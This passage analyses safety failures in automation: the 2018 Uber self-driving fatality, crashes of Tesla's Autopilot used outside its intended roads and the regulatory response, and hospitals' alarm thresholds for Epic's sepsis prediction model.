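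Each time the system changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not work out which way Herzberg was walking. It instead used a standard assumption for each label, such as that a vehicle in a lane will travel along the lane. It had no assumption that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might cross. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

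The car slowed a little in the last few seconds because it was approaching a planned right turn. The data don't show whether the gradual slowdown began before Vasquez took over. She started steering 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car was going 39 mph at impact.

People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed between intersections. The company trained operators on a closed course where motorized dummies stepped into the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber intended the system for city streets, by day and night and at up to 45 mph, but the software had no proper way to handle jaywalkers.

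### What braking sooner could have done

A rough calculation shows the effect of the one-second delay. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 meters per second (m/s). Its recorded speeds imply that it was about 22 meters from the point of impact.

For constant braking, the final speed *v* follows from the starting speed *v₀*, the deceleration *a* and the distance *d*:

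*v*² = *v₀*² − 2*ad*

If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from the first instant, it would have reached Herzberg at about 8 m/s (18 mph), since *v*² = 19.3² − (2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 64.

But Uber's system also limited jerk, the rate at which braking could build, to 5 m/s³, so braking needed 1.4 seconds to reach its full 7 m/s². After *t* seconds of braking, the car's speed would be 19.3 − 2.5*t*² m/s, and it would have traveled 19.3*t* − (5/6)*t*³ meters. It would cover the 22 meters in about 1.22 seconds and still be moving at 15.6 m/s, or 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which by the same method gives a speed of about 24 mph after 22 meters.

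| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 39 mph |
| Building at 5 m/s³, Uber's limit at the time | about 35 mph |
| Building at 20 m/s³, Uber's later limit | about 24 mph |
| Full 7 m/s² at once | about 18 mph |

This is a simplified calculation, not a reconstruction. It ignores the time brakes take to respond. It also ignores that the car was already slowing for the turn, which would lower the 35 mph figure by roughly 4 mph. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would also have delayed the car by about 0.4 seconds, enough time for Herzberg to walk another half a meter at an ordinary pace.

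Removing the delay alone would thus have made only a modest difference, because the jerk limit would still have kept the car from braking hard in time. But police found that the car itself could slow at an average of 0.92 times gravity on that road. If it had braked that hard from the first instant, it would have stopped in just under 21 meters, barely short of Herzberg.

### Volvo's simulation

Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded if it had been on. It modeled 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, based on video from the car, and assumed that the driver did nothing. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

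Volvo's system would have begun braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's recognized an emergency. Most of its advantage would have come from braking hard immediately. Its warning would also have come 2.3 seconds earlier than the alert Vasquez got. The NTSB's figures imply that a driver had to be braking fully about 2 seconds before impact to stop short of Herzberg. That would have left half a second after the warning to look up and brake fully. A distracted driver would probably have needed longer, but even braking late would have slowed the car somewhat.

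The result depends on favorable assumptions. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The system's pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began. According to the NTSB, the system could slow the car by at most 28 mph to protect a pedestrian. From 43 mph, the car would still be going about 15 mph, which is hard to reconcile with impacts below 10 mph. Volvo also had a commercial interest in showing that its product would have worked.

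Independent tests support the general conclusion, though not the exact figures. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model at the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing program, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, traveling at up to 37 mph, avoided an adult dummy crossing its path. The NTSB concluded only that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

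### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, and the other sat beside them and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more test vehicles. Vasquez began her training in the recording job and switched to working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash.

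The tablet made recording easier, but the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use it. The NTSB also noted that a second person could notice hazards and remind the driver to pay attention. Someone in the passenger seat would probably have objected to what Vasquez was doing. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward it. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

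Uber banned phone use and had a camera pointed at the driver's seat. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed recordings and found 18 operators breaking the rule. It fired nine and retrained nine. But managers checked the video infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings. She had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times and had won a performance award in late 2017. Like the Patriot crews, she was watching a system that rarely required her to intervene. Investigators call the resulting inattention automation complacency, and it tends to increase as automation improves.

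Uber had a separate reason for each change. Volvo's automatic braking interfered with Uber's radars, the delay reduced false alarms, and the tablet seemed to make a second operator unnecessary. But somebody needed to consider the changes together, because an attentive operator could compensate for the missing automatic braking, and a second operator could help keep the first attentive. Uber's self-driving group had over 1,000 staff but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, was also responsible for safety.

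### A test that no regulator reviewed

Arizona let companies test self-driving cars without applying for permission. A 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside or outside the vehicle, be able to direct its movement if necessary. A new order on 1 March 2018 required a written statement from companies testing with nobody in the car, but the state's transportation department had no process for checking it. Uber always had an operator aboard, so it submitted nothing. Eight days after the crash, the governor told the department to suspend Uber's testing.

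The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, did not require automatic emergency braking, so switching it off was legal. The NTSB explained this in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021).

The approved description of this system, one of the four, was nearly empty. Uber had approved its own arrangement and Volvo had cooperated, but no public authority had decided whether the car could run without its factory braking. The braking software ran as Uber had configured it, but the supervision did not follow Uber's procedures, which called for an operator with eyes on the road, hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake.

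Other states asked for more. California required a permit, special training for operators and prior testing under controlled conditions. Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance, which state officials said the crash had influenced, asked for either a second operator or enhanced training in tests above 25 mph. The process was voluntary, but all six developers testing there applied, and the state asked each for more information before granting a permit. It is unclear how much such reviews improve safety, and the NTSB knew of no comprehensive study. California publishes how often systems hand back control, and the NTSB noted criticism that this might encourage developers to let a system continue in riskier situations.

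### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety report from every company testing a self-driving system on public roads, and to evaluate those reports. Submission was then voluntary, and only 16 developers had submitted one by the time of the NTSB's report, while California had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator aboard. NHTSA (2020) declined, and its acting administrator, James Owens, replied that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to improve transparency and safety.

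He was right that nobody had a standard measure of how well a driving system perceives the road, and that official approval without one could give false confidence. But even without such a measure, a reviewer can ask a company which factory safeguards it has turned off and what it has put in their place, and a truthful answer from Uber would have exposed the problem.

As of April 2026, the NTSB's page *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* listed NHTSA's response to both recommendations as unacceptable. The board had also recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and have experts review it. It wrote to the governor in December 2019 asking for a reply within 90 days, but the page still listed those recommendations as awaiting a response.

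Two other recommendations are closed. The NTSB recommended that the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators tell the states about the crash and encourage them to review applications, and it judged the association's action acceptable. It also recommended that Uber's group finish setting up a formal safety management system. According to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the board closed that recommendation in April 2024, and another developer has acquired the group.

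Meanwhile, Uber had made many of the needed changes. It went back to two operators, installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and ended action suppression. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after ending action suppression, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

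In 2026 the board applied a similar lesson to cars on sale when it recommended that Ford require automatic emergency braking to be engaged while its BlueCruise partial-automation system is in use.

### The operator as a "moral crumple zone"

Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case. The office did not explain its reasoning, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted, so the decision is hard to assess. Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

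The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases of this kind. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator who had only limited control over what happened takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and its makers.

The criminal case fits the part about blame. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona program, but only the operator was convicted of a crime. The accident investigators spread responsibility more widely. They named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the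 collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

The part about limited control fits this case less well, because Vasquez could brake or steer at any moment. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. In a police test at the same hour, an officer driving the car slowly could see a similarly dressed person from 637 feet away. Vasquez was also breaking a rule she knew.

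*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the *Arizona State Law Journal*'s site, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in Vasquez's position to respond instantly. Someone watching the road would have had two to four seconds to respond, which is short but not instant, while someone relying on the car to warn them would have had only 0.2 seconds.

Elish's idea therefore works better as a description of the job Uber created than as an excuse for what Vasquez did in it. Suppose she had left her phone in her bag and her mind had wandered because she was on her seventy-fourth trip along the same route. Volvo's braking would still have been off, Uber's system would still have waited a second without warning her, and the passenger seat would still have been empty. Herzberg might well have died in the same way, and Vasquez would have been a moral crumple zone in Elish's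 full sense.

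## Tesla's driver assistance: limits stated but not enforced

Uber's test cars would drive themselves only on streets the company had mapped. Tesla is less strict with Autopilot, the driver assistance it sells to the public. The owner's manual names the roads Autopilot is meant for, but the software lets drivers use it on others. In three fatal crashes between 2016 and 2023, a Tesla using Autopilot on a highway outside the manual's limits hit a truck crossing its path.

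### Where Autopilot is meant to work

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is Level 2, or partial automation, on the industry's usual scale, which the engineering body SAE International publishes. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over at any moment.

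An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is supposed to work, such as road type, weather, light and speed range. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* lists the domain Tesla gave for Autopilot. It covers limited-access highways, which traffic enters and leaves only by ramps, with clear lane markings and no cross traffic. It excludes city streets, winding roads with sharp curves, and weather with poor visibility. Full Self-Driving, a more capable package that also needs constant supervision, can steer on city streets, so the intended use of a Tesla depends on which software is in use.

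There was a technical reason to exclude roads with cross traffic. After the first of the three crashes, federal regulators asked carmakers about their automatic emergency braking. In cars up to the 2016 model year, no carmaker had designed it to brake for a vehicle crossing the car's path. The driver was therefore the only reliable protection against a crossing truck.

### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown was driving a Model S at 74 mph on US-27A near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. Neither Brown nor the car braked when a truck turned left across his lanes, and the car went under the truck's trailer, killing him.

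NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) separates Tesla's "hard" constraints, which the software enforced, from its "soft" ones, which were only advice to the driver. The hard constraints included a fastened seat belt, some speed caps and a check that the driver's hands were moving the wheel. The advice to use Autosteer on limited-access roads was a soft constraint.

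The software limited the car's speed by road type, but it classified roads differently from the manual. It treated State Road 24, where Brown began his trip, as "non-preferred" because it had no center divider, and held the car to 5 mph over the speed limit there. It treated US-27A as "preferred" because it had a divider, and allowed the car to go up to 90 mph, although trucks could cross the road at ordinary intersections.

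The check on the driver was also weak. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, about 1 percent of that time. It displayed seven warnings, six of which progressed to a chime, but it never escalated to switching itself off.

The NTSB found that the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention caused the crash. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed, because it let Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla advised against. The board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to build in technical limits so that such systems work only in the conditions they were designed for. One board member, Christopher Hart, added that the advice in Tesla's manual, "highways and limited-access roads", was ambiguous because US-27A is arguably a highway. He also doubted that many owners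 read the manual.

NHTSA had already closed its own inquiry into 43,781 cars, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), after finding no defect in the design of their crash-avoidance systems. The two agencies' findings are compatible, because a system can work as designed even when drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

### Delray Beach, 2019

Tesla updated Autopilot in September 2016 to warn inattentive drivers sooner and lock them out for up to an hour after three warnings, but it did not restrict where drivers could use the system. On 1 March 2019, a man commuting to work in a Model 3 hit a truck crossing US 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, and died much as Brown had. The five-mile stretch around the crash had 34 side roads and driveways.

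Stricter monitoring of the driver could hardly have helped. He switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At 69 mph, the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds without hands on the wheel. A European rule adopted before the crash required a warning after 15 seconds, which would still have been too late. If Autosteer had not been able to engage on that road, he would have had to steer and would probably have been looking ahead.

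Tesla disagreed that it should enforce such a limit. During another investigation, it told the NTSB that operational design domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment." It said Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive.

On this view, a driver who pulls the stalk to engage Autopilot both operates the system and authorizes its use, as a deployer would. Tesla has a point, since drivers decide where to use ordinary cruise control, and the law holds them responsible for the car. But authorizing a use is supposed to include accepting a known risk. A hospital committee can ask a pump's manufacturer what its sensors miss, whereas a commuter has only the manual and his own experience with the car. This driver took that road every day, so Autopilot had probably handled it well many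 times.

The NTSB had also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers enforce their limits. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to do so and would act if it found a safety defect. In its findings on Delray Beach, the board named two contributing factors that had not been in its probable cause for Williston: Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot's use and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify enforcement. The other five carmakers had told the board what they planned to do about the limits, and the board rated their responses acceptable, but Tesla had not formally answered.

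Tesla intended Autopilot for limited-access highways but configured it to engage wherever it could detect adequate lane markings. It was running on a road with many driveways, and no regulator had approved or refused that use.

### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

NHTSA began a broader investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents in which Teslas using Autosteer were involved with stationary emergency vehicles. It closed the case on 25 April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarizes the result. Investigators reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

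| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left the road where traction was low, for example in the wet | 145 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road | 111 |

All 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people, were in the first group. The crashes in the last group resemble the mode confusion in the Patriot case. Moving the wheel firmly enough canceled Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so a driver could believe the car was still steering itself.

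A companion document, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), describes the method. Investigators had sources such as onboard video and data logs for 446 crashes. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts, with video and logs for some. They could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of those, including 19 where it was visible for ten seconds or more. The drivers had met Tesla's requirements for attention and crashed anyway, so a hand on the wheel was evidently a poor sign that someone was watching the road.

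NHTSA compared Autopilot with other Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining permissive automation with weak monitoring of the driver. Other systems it tested let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed, while Autosteer resisted the adjustment and then shut off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. The agency also criticized the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

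The investigation could not establish whether Autopilot makes driving more or less dangerous overall. Tesla mostly learns of a crash automatically only if it sets off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to police. NHTSA therefore relied on how the crashes happened, not on a crash rate. It also did not publish how many of the 467 crashes took place on roads Autopilot was not designed for, so its findings are better evidence about driver attention than about use on the wrong roads. One of its examples concerns both. In July 2023, seven years after the Williston crash, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, struck a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway.

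### The hidden monitoring setting

While NHTSA was studying how Autopilot keeps drivers attentive, a hacker known as @greentheonly found a setting that turned off the reminders to hold the wheel. The hacker named it "Elon Mode" after Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, according to Fox Business' *Tesla's hidden 'Elon Mode' causes NHTSA regulators concerns over autopilot mode safety*. In a June 2023 post reproduced in Tesla North's *Federal Regulators Probe Tesla's 'Elon Mode' Amid Safety Concerns* (2023), the hacker said that owners could not reach the setting through the car's menus, but that it could be "controlled remotely".

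On 26 July 2023 NHTSA's acting chief counsel, John Donaldson (2023), sent Tesla a legally binding order to answer questions about the setting. NHTSA had been investigating for nearly two years, and he wrote that it had "recently" become aware of the setting. The agency was concerned that Tesla had put it in customers' cars, and that more drivers might try to activate it now that the public knew it existed. Donaldson asked how many engineering and customer cars had the software and how many had the setting switched on. He also asked how to activate it, why Tesla had installed it in customers' cars, and whether any of those cars had crashed. Tesla faced penalties of up to $26,315 a day if it did not answer fully.

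Tesla answered on the deadline, 25 August. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Special Order sent to Tesla* (2023) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for the entire response, so there is no public version. Outsiders still do not know how many customers, if any, drove with the setting on. NHTSA did not mention the setting in its closing summary.

A company's engineers might have good reasons to use such a setting, for example to test the software without constant reminders. But the regulator was judging whether Autopilot's safeguards were adequate, and it had not known that Tesla's software contained a way to relax one of them. If the setting had been on in a car that crashed, investigators who assumed the standard configuration could have misread the driver's behavior.

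### The recall of December 2023

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023, nearly every car it had built for the US market with Autosteer. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Tesla conceded that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances, but wrote that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. The report describes basic Autosteer as "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's earlier position that the driver sets the limits.

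The remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides it into five parts:

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers confuse the modes | An optional setting in which an accidental steering override also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements when approaching traffic controls |
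| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they engage it | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on the car's cabin camera |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

None of these changes prevents a driver from using Autopilot on a road outside its domain. The second change, as NHTSA describes it, might not have taken effect at Delray Beach, because that stretch of US 441 had no traffic signals and the stop sign faced the truck. Tesla describes the change more broadly and also mentions extra checks when a driver switches Autosteer on and when a driver uses it away from controlled-access highways.

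NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall on the day it closed the main investigation. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes in updated cars, nine of them frontal. That number alone is not enough to tell whether the update reduced crashes, but other evidence raised doubts about its effectiveness. In the agency's preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, the update did not make warnings begin any earlier. The setting meant to reduce mode confusion was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Transport Topics (*NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*) that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy".

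By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few mechanical recalls reach that rate, but the figure counts only installations. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the update keeps drivers attentive.

### The Benavides verdict

A jury considered how to divide responsibility between Tesla and a driver who misused Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

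In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33 percent of the responsibility and the driver the rest. Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news site relaying coverage by the electric-car publication Electrek, puts Tesla's share of compensatory damages at about $43 million. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, bringing the total it owes to about $243 million.

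Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find both that the car was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict.

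A manufacturers' association has also told the court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving, Kang reports in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (2026). Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cap punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. With Tesla's compensatory damages at $43 million, the cap would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers counters that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products, Curley reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026).

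McGee behaved recklessly, and the jury gave him most of the blame. But it also held Tesla partly responsible, even though McGee chose to use Autopilot on that road. The road had a stop sign, so it was not a controlled-access highway, and software that restricted Autosteer to such highways would have kept it off there. If the verdict stands, carmakers that state a limit without enforcing it will face a larger financial risk. An appeals court could still reverse the verdict on grounds that have little to do with enforcement.

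### Full Self-Driving and the Korean activations

Regulators have since turned to Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 2.4 million cars and examines whether the software detects when poor visibility has degraded its performance and warns the driver. The agency closed that preliminary evaluation in March 2026. This does not necessarily clear the system, since NHTSA also closes preliminary evaluations when it moves on to a deeper analysis. In April it closed an inquiry into a feature that drives the car to its owner in a parking lot, and did not seek a recall. Electrek reports that NHTSA had found 159 incidents but no injuries, and that it considered Tesla's six software updates sufficient. SlashGear's *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode* notes that California demanded changes to Tesla's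 "self-driving" marketing because the cars still need supervision.

In South Korea, some owners have switched on Full Self-Driving in cars not approved for it. Police in Seoul announced on 27 October 2026 that they had booked 80 people and seized 21 activation devices, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police book 80 people for illegally activating Tesla's Full Self-Driving mode*. The suspects allegedly bought the devices abroad or built their own, and traded advice on how to keep the activation out of the car's records. If convicted, they could be fined up to 20 million won (about $15,000) or imprisoned for up to two years. Police cited confirmed safety risks, but they described only possible errors and did not mention any crashes.

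Korea's approval depends on where Tesla built the car. A trade agreement exempts American-built Teslas from Korean safety certification, while the Model 3 and Model Y come from Shanghai and have not passed it. One market research firm counted 47,458 eligible cars out of 229,311. UA.News' *Seoul police investigate 80 Tesla drivers over FSD unlocking* cites a much lower government figure of 4,292 out of 180,684. The rule is an odd guide to safety, since being built in America does not make a car better at driving on Korean roads, but it still bars owners from authorizing the feature themselves.

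Tesla enforces this limit. *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers for unlocking restricted full self-driving*, from Tom's Hardware, explains that the company installs the same computer in every car and uses a regional software lock to keep the feature off where it isn't approved. In April 2026, Tesla also began detecting unlocking devices remotely and disabling the feature in affected cars. Some owners defeated the lock, and others may have escaped detection, but the 80 suspects are a tiny fraction of the cars the lock covers. An owner needs special equipment and has to break the law to get around the lock, while using Autopilot on US 441 required neither.

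### Should the software refuse?

Tesla has long argued that Autopilot makes driving safer. After the NTSB's Williston findings, it told Fortune (2017) that the system "significantly increases safety", citing a government study that suggested it reduced crashes. If so, strictly limiting the roads where Autopilot works would make some drives less safe. For example, an otherwise attentive driver who gets tired on a long rural road might drift out of the lane without a system to keep the car in it.

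Even if Autopilot reduced crashes on average across all roads, it could still be unsafe on roads with cross traffic. Determining whether it is safe there would require crash rates by type of road, with the system on and off, for drivers as inattentive as real ones. Public data of this kind are lacking. In 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage with and without Autopilot, broken down by model and hardware but not by type of road.

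Some limits are also easier to enforce than others. A car can determine the type of road from its position and a map, and the NTSB concluded in 2017 that existing systems could do this. But maps contain errors, and a car that abruptly turned off Autosteer at the end of a highway would create a new hazard. Limits on use in rain, in glare or on slippery roads are harder to enforce, because the car must detect these conditions with the same sensors they impair. Restricting the system to certain roads also does not protect a driver who looks away on a freeway, where two of the other Tesla crashes the NTSB investigated took place.

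Even so, there is a strong case for making Autopilot refuse to engage on roads with cross traffic. Tesla's defense of wider use depends on drivers staying attentive, and NHTSA found hundreds of crashes in which they apparently had not. Tesla also has intermediate options, such as lower speed caps off the highway, which it used in 2016 on roads it considered unsuitable. If Tesla has evidence that Autopilot is safe on roads like US 441, it can widen the stated domain and defend that decision to regulators. Until it does, drivers must decide whether to use Autopilot on those roads with far less information than Tesla has.

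## The Epic sepsis model: hospitals choosing the alarm threshold

Epic Systems, a large maker of electronic health records, openly leaves a key safety setting in its sepsis model to its customers. The model gives each patient a risk score, and the hospital decides how high a score sets off an alarm. Epic is the developer, the hospital is the deployer, and the nurses and doctors who receive the alarms are the operators.

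In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) links each hour of delay in treatment to about 4 percent higher mortality. An early warning could therefore save lives, but hospital staff learn to ignore warnings when too many are false.

### From score to alarm

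Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 using vital signs, laboratory results and other data in the patient's record. A higher score means a higher risk, but Dutta and colleagues point out that a patient who scores 60 does not have a 60 percent chance of sepsis.

The software shows an alert when a patient's score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. A lower threshold produces more alerts, and a higher one may miss patients (MedCity News, 2021). Epic recommended that hospitals evaluating the current version start with a threshold of 25, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). Many health systems also let staff mute a patient's alerts for some hours, which also affects what the model does in practice.

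At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who set off an alarm, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who do not. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

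### The 2021 test at Michigan

Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals were using it before outsiders had tested it properly. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it against the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalizations, or 7 percent.

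The model's AUC among Michigan Medicine patients was 0.63. Epic's documents had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Michigan set the alarm threshold at 6, within the range Epic suggested. At that threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33 percent and a specificity of 83 percent. It missed 1,709 cases of sepsis and set off alarms in 18 percent of all hospitalizations.

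At those rates, 70 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the model catches 23 of them and misses 47. It also raises alarms for 158 (17 percent) of the other 930. Staff therefore respond to 181 alarms to find 23 cases, or about one case for every eight alarms.

Epic replied that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the threshold was low, suitable for a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses on the wards. This is a fair point about false alarms, since a dedicated team can check more patients than a ward nurse with other work to do. But with a higher threshold, the model would have missed more than the 67 percent of cases it already missed, and its AUC would not have improved. Dutta and colleagues describe the first version as having static coefficients, so tuning it mostly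 meant changing the threshold and deciding who would receive the alerts.

The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic had trained the model on hospital billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that meant little to patients.

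Epic also told TechTarget, in *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, that the model would likely have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis and set off an alarm, but had not received antibiotics in time. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that 60 percent of the 1,709 patients the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who did not. The model therefore flagged roughly one in five of the patients with sepsis who were not treated in time, the group that most needed a warning.

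A weak model can still help if a hospital uses it well. Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes a randomized trial in an emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where patients received antibiotics faster and did better with Epic's warning system. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as to doctors and nurses. The trial tested the alerts together with the staff's response, while the Michigan study tested only the scores.

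### The same threshold with different patients

The number of alarms can change sharply even if a hospital never changes its threshold. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts the model would have generated before and during the first wave of COVID-19. They applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital and allowed at most one alert per patient per day.

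| | Before COVID-19 | Three weeks after the first case |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That can explain the higher share, but the total number of alerts also rose by 43 percent, when staff were already stretched. The study did not measure how many alerts were correct. Even correct alerts might have helped little, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, and COVID-19 is a viral disease.

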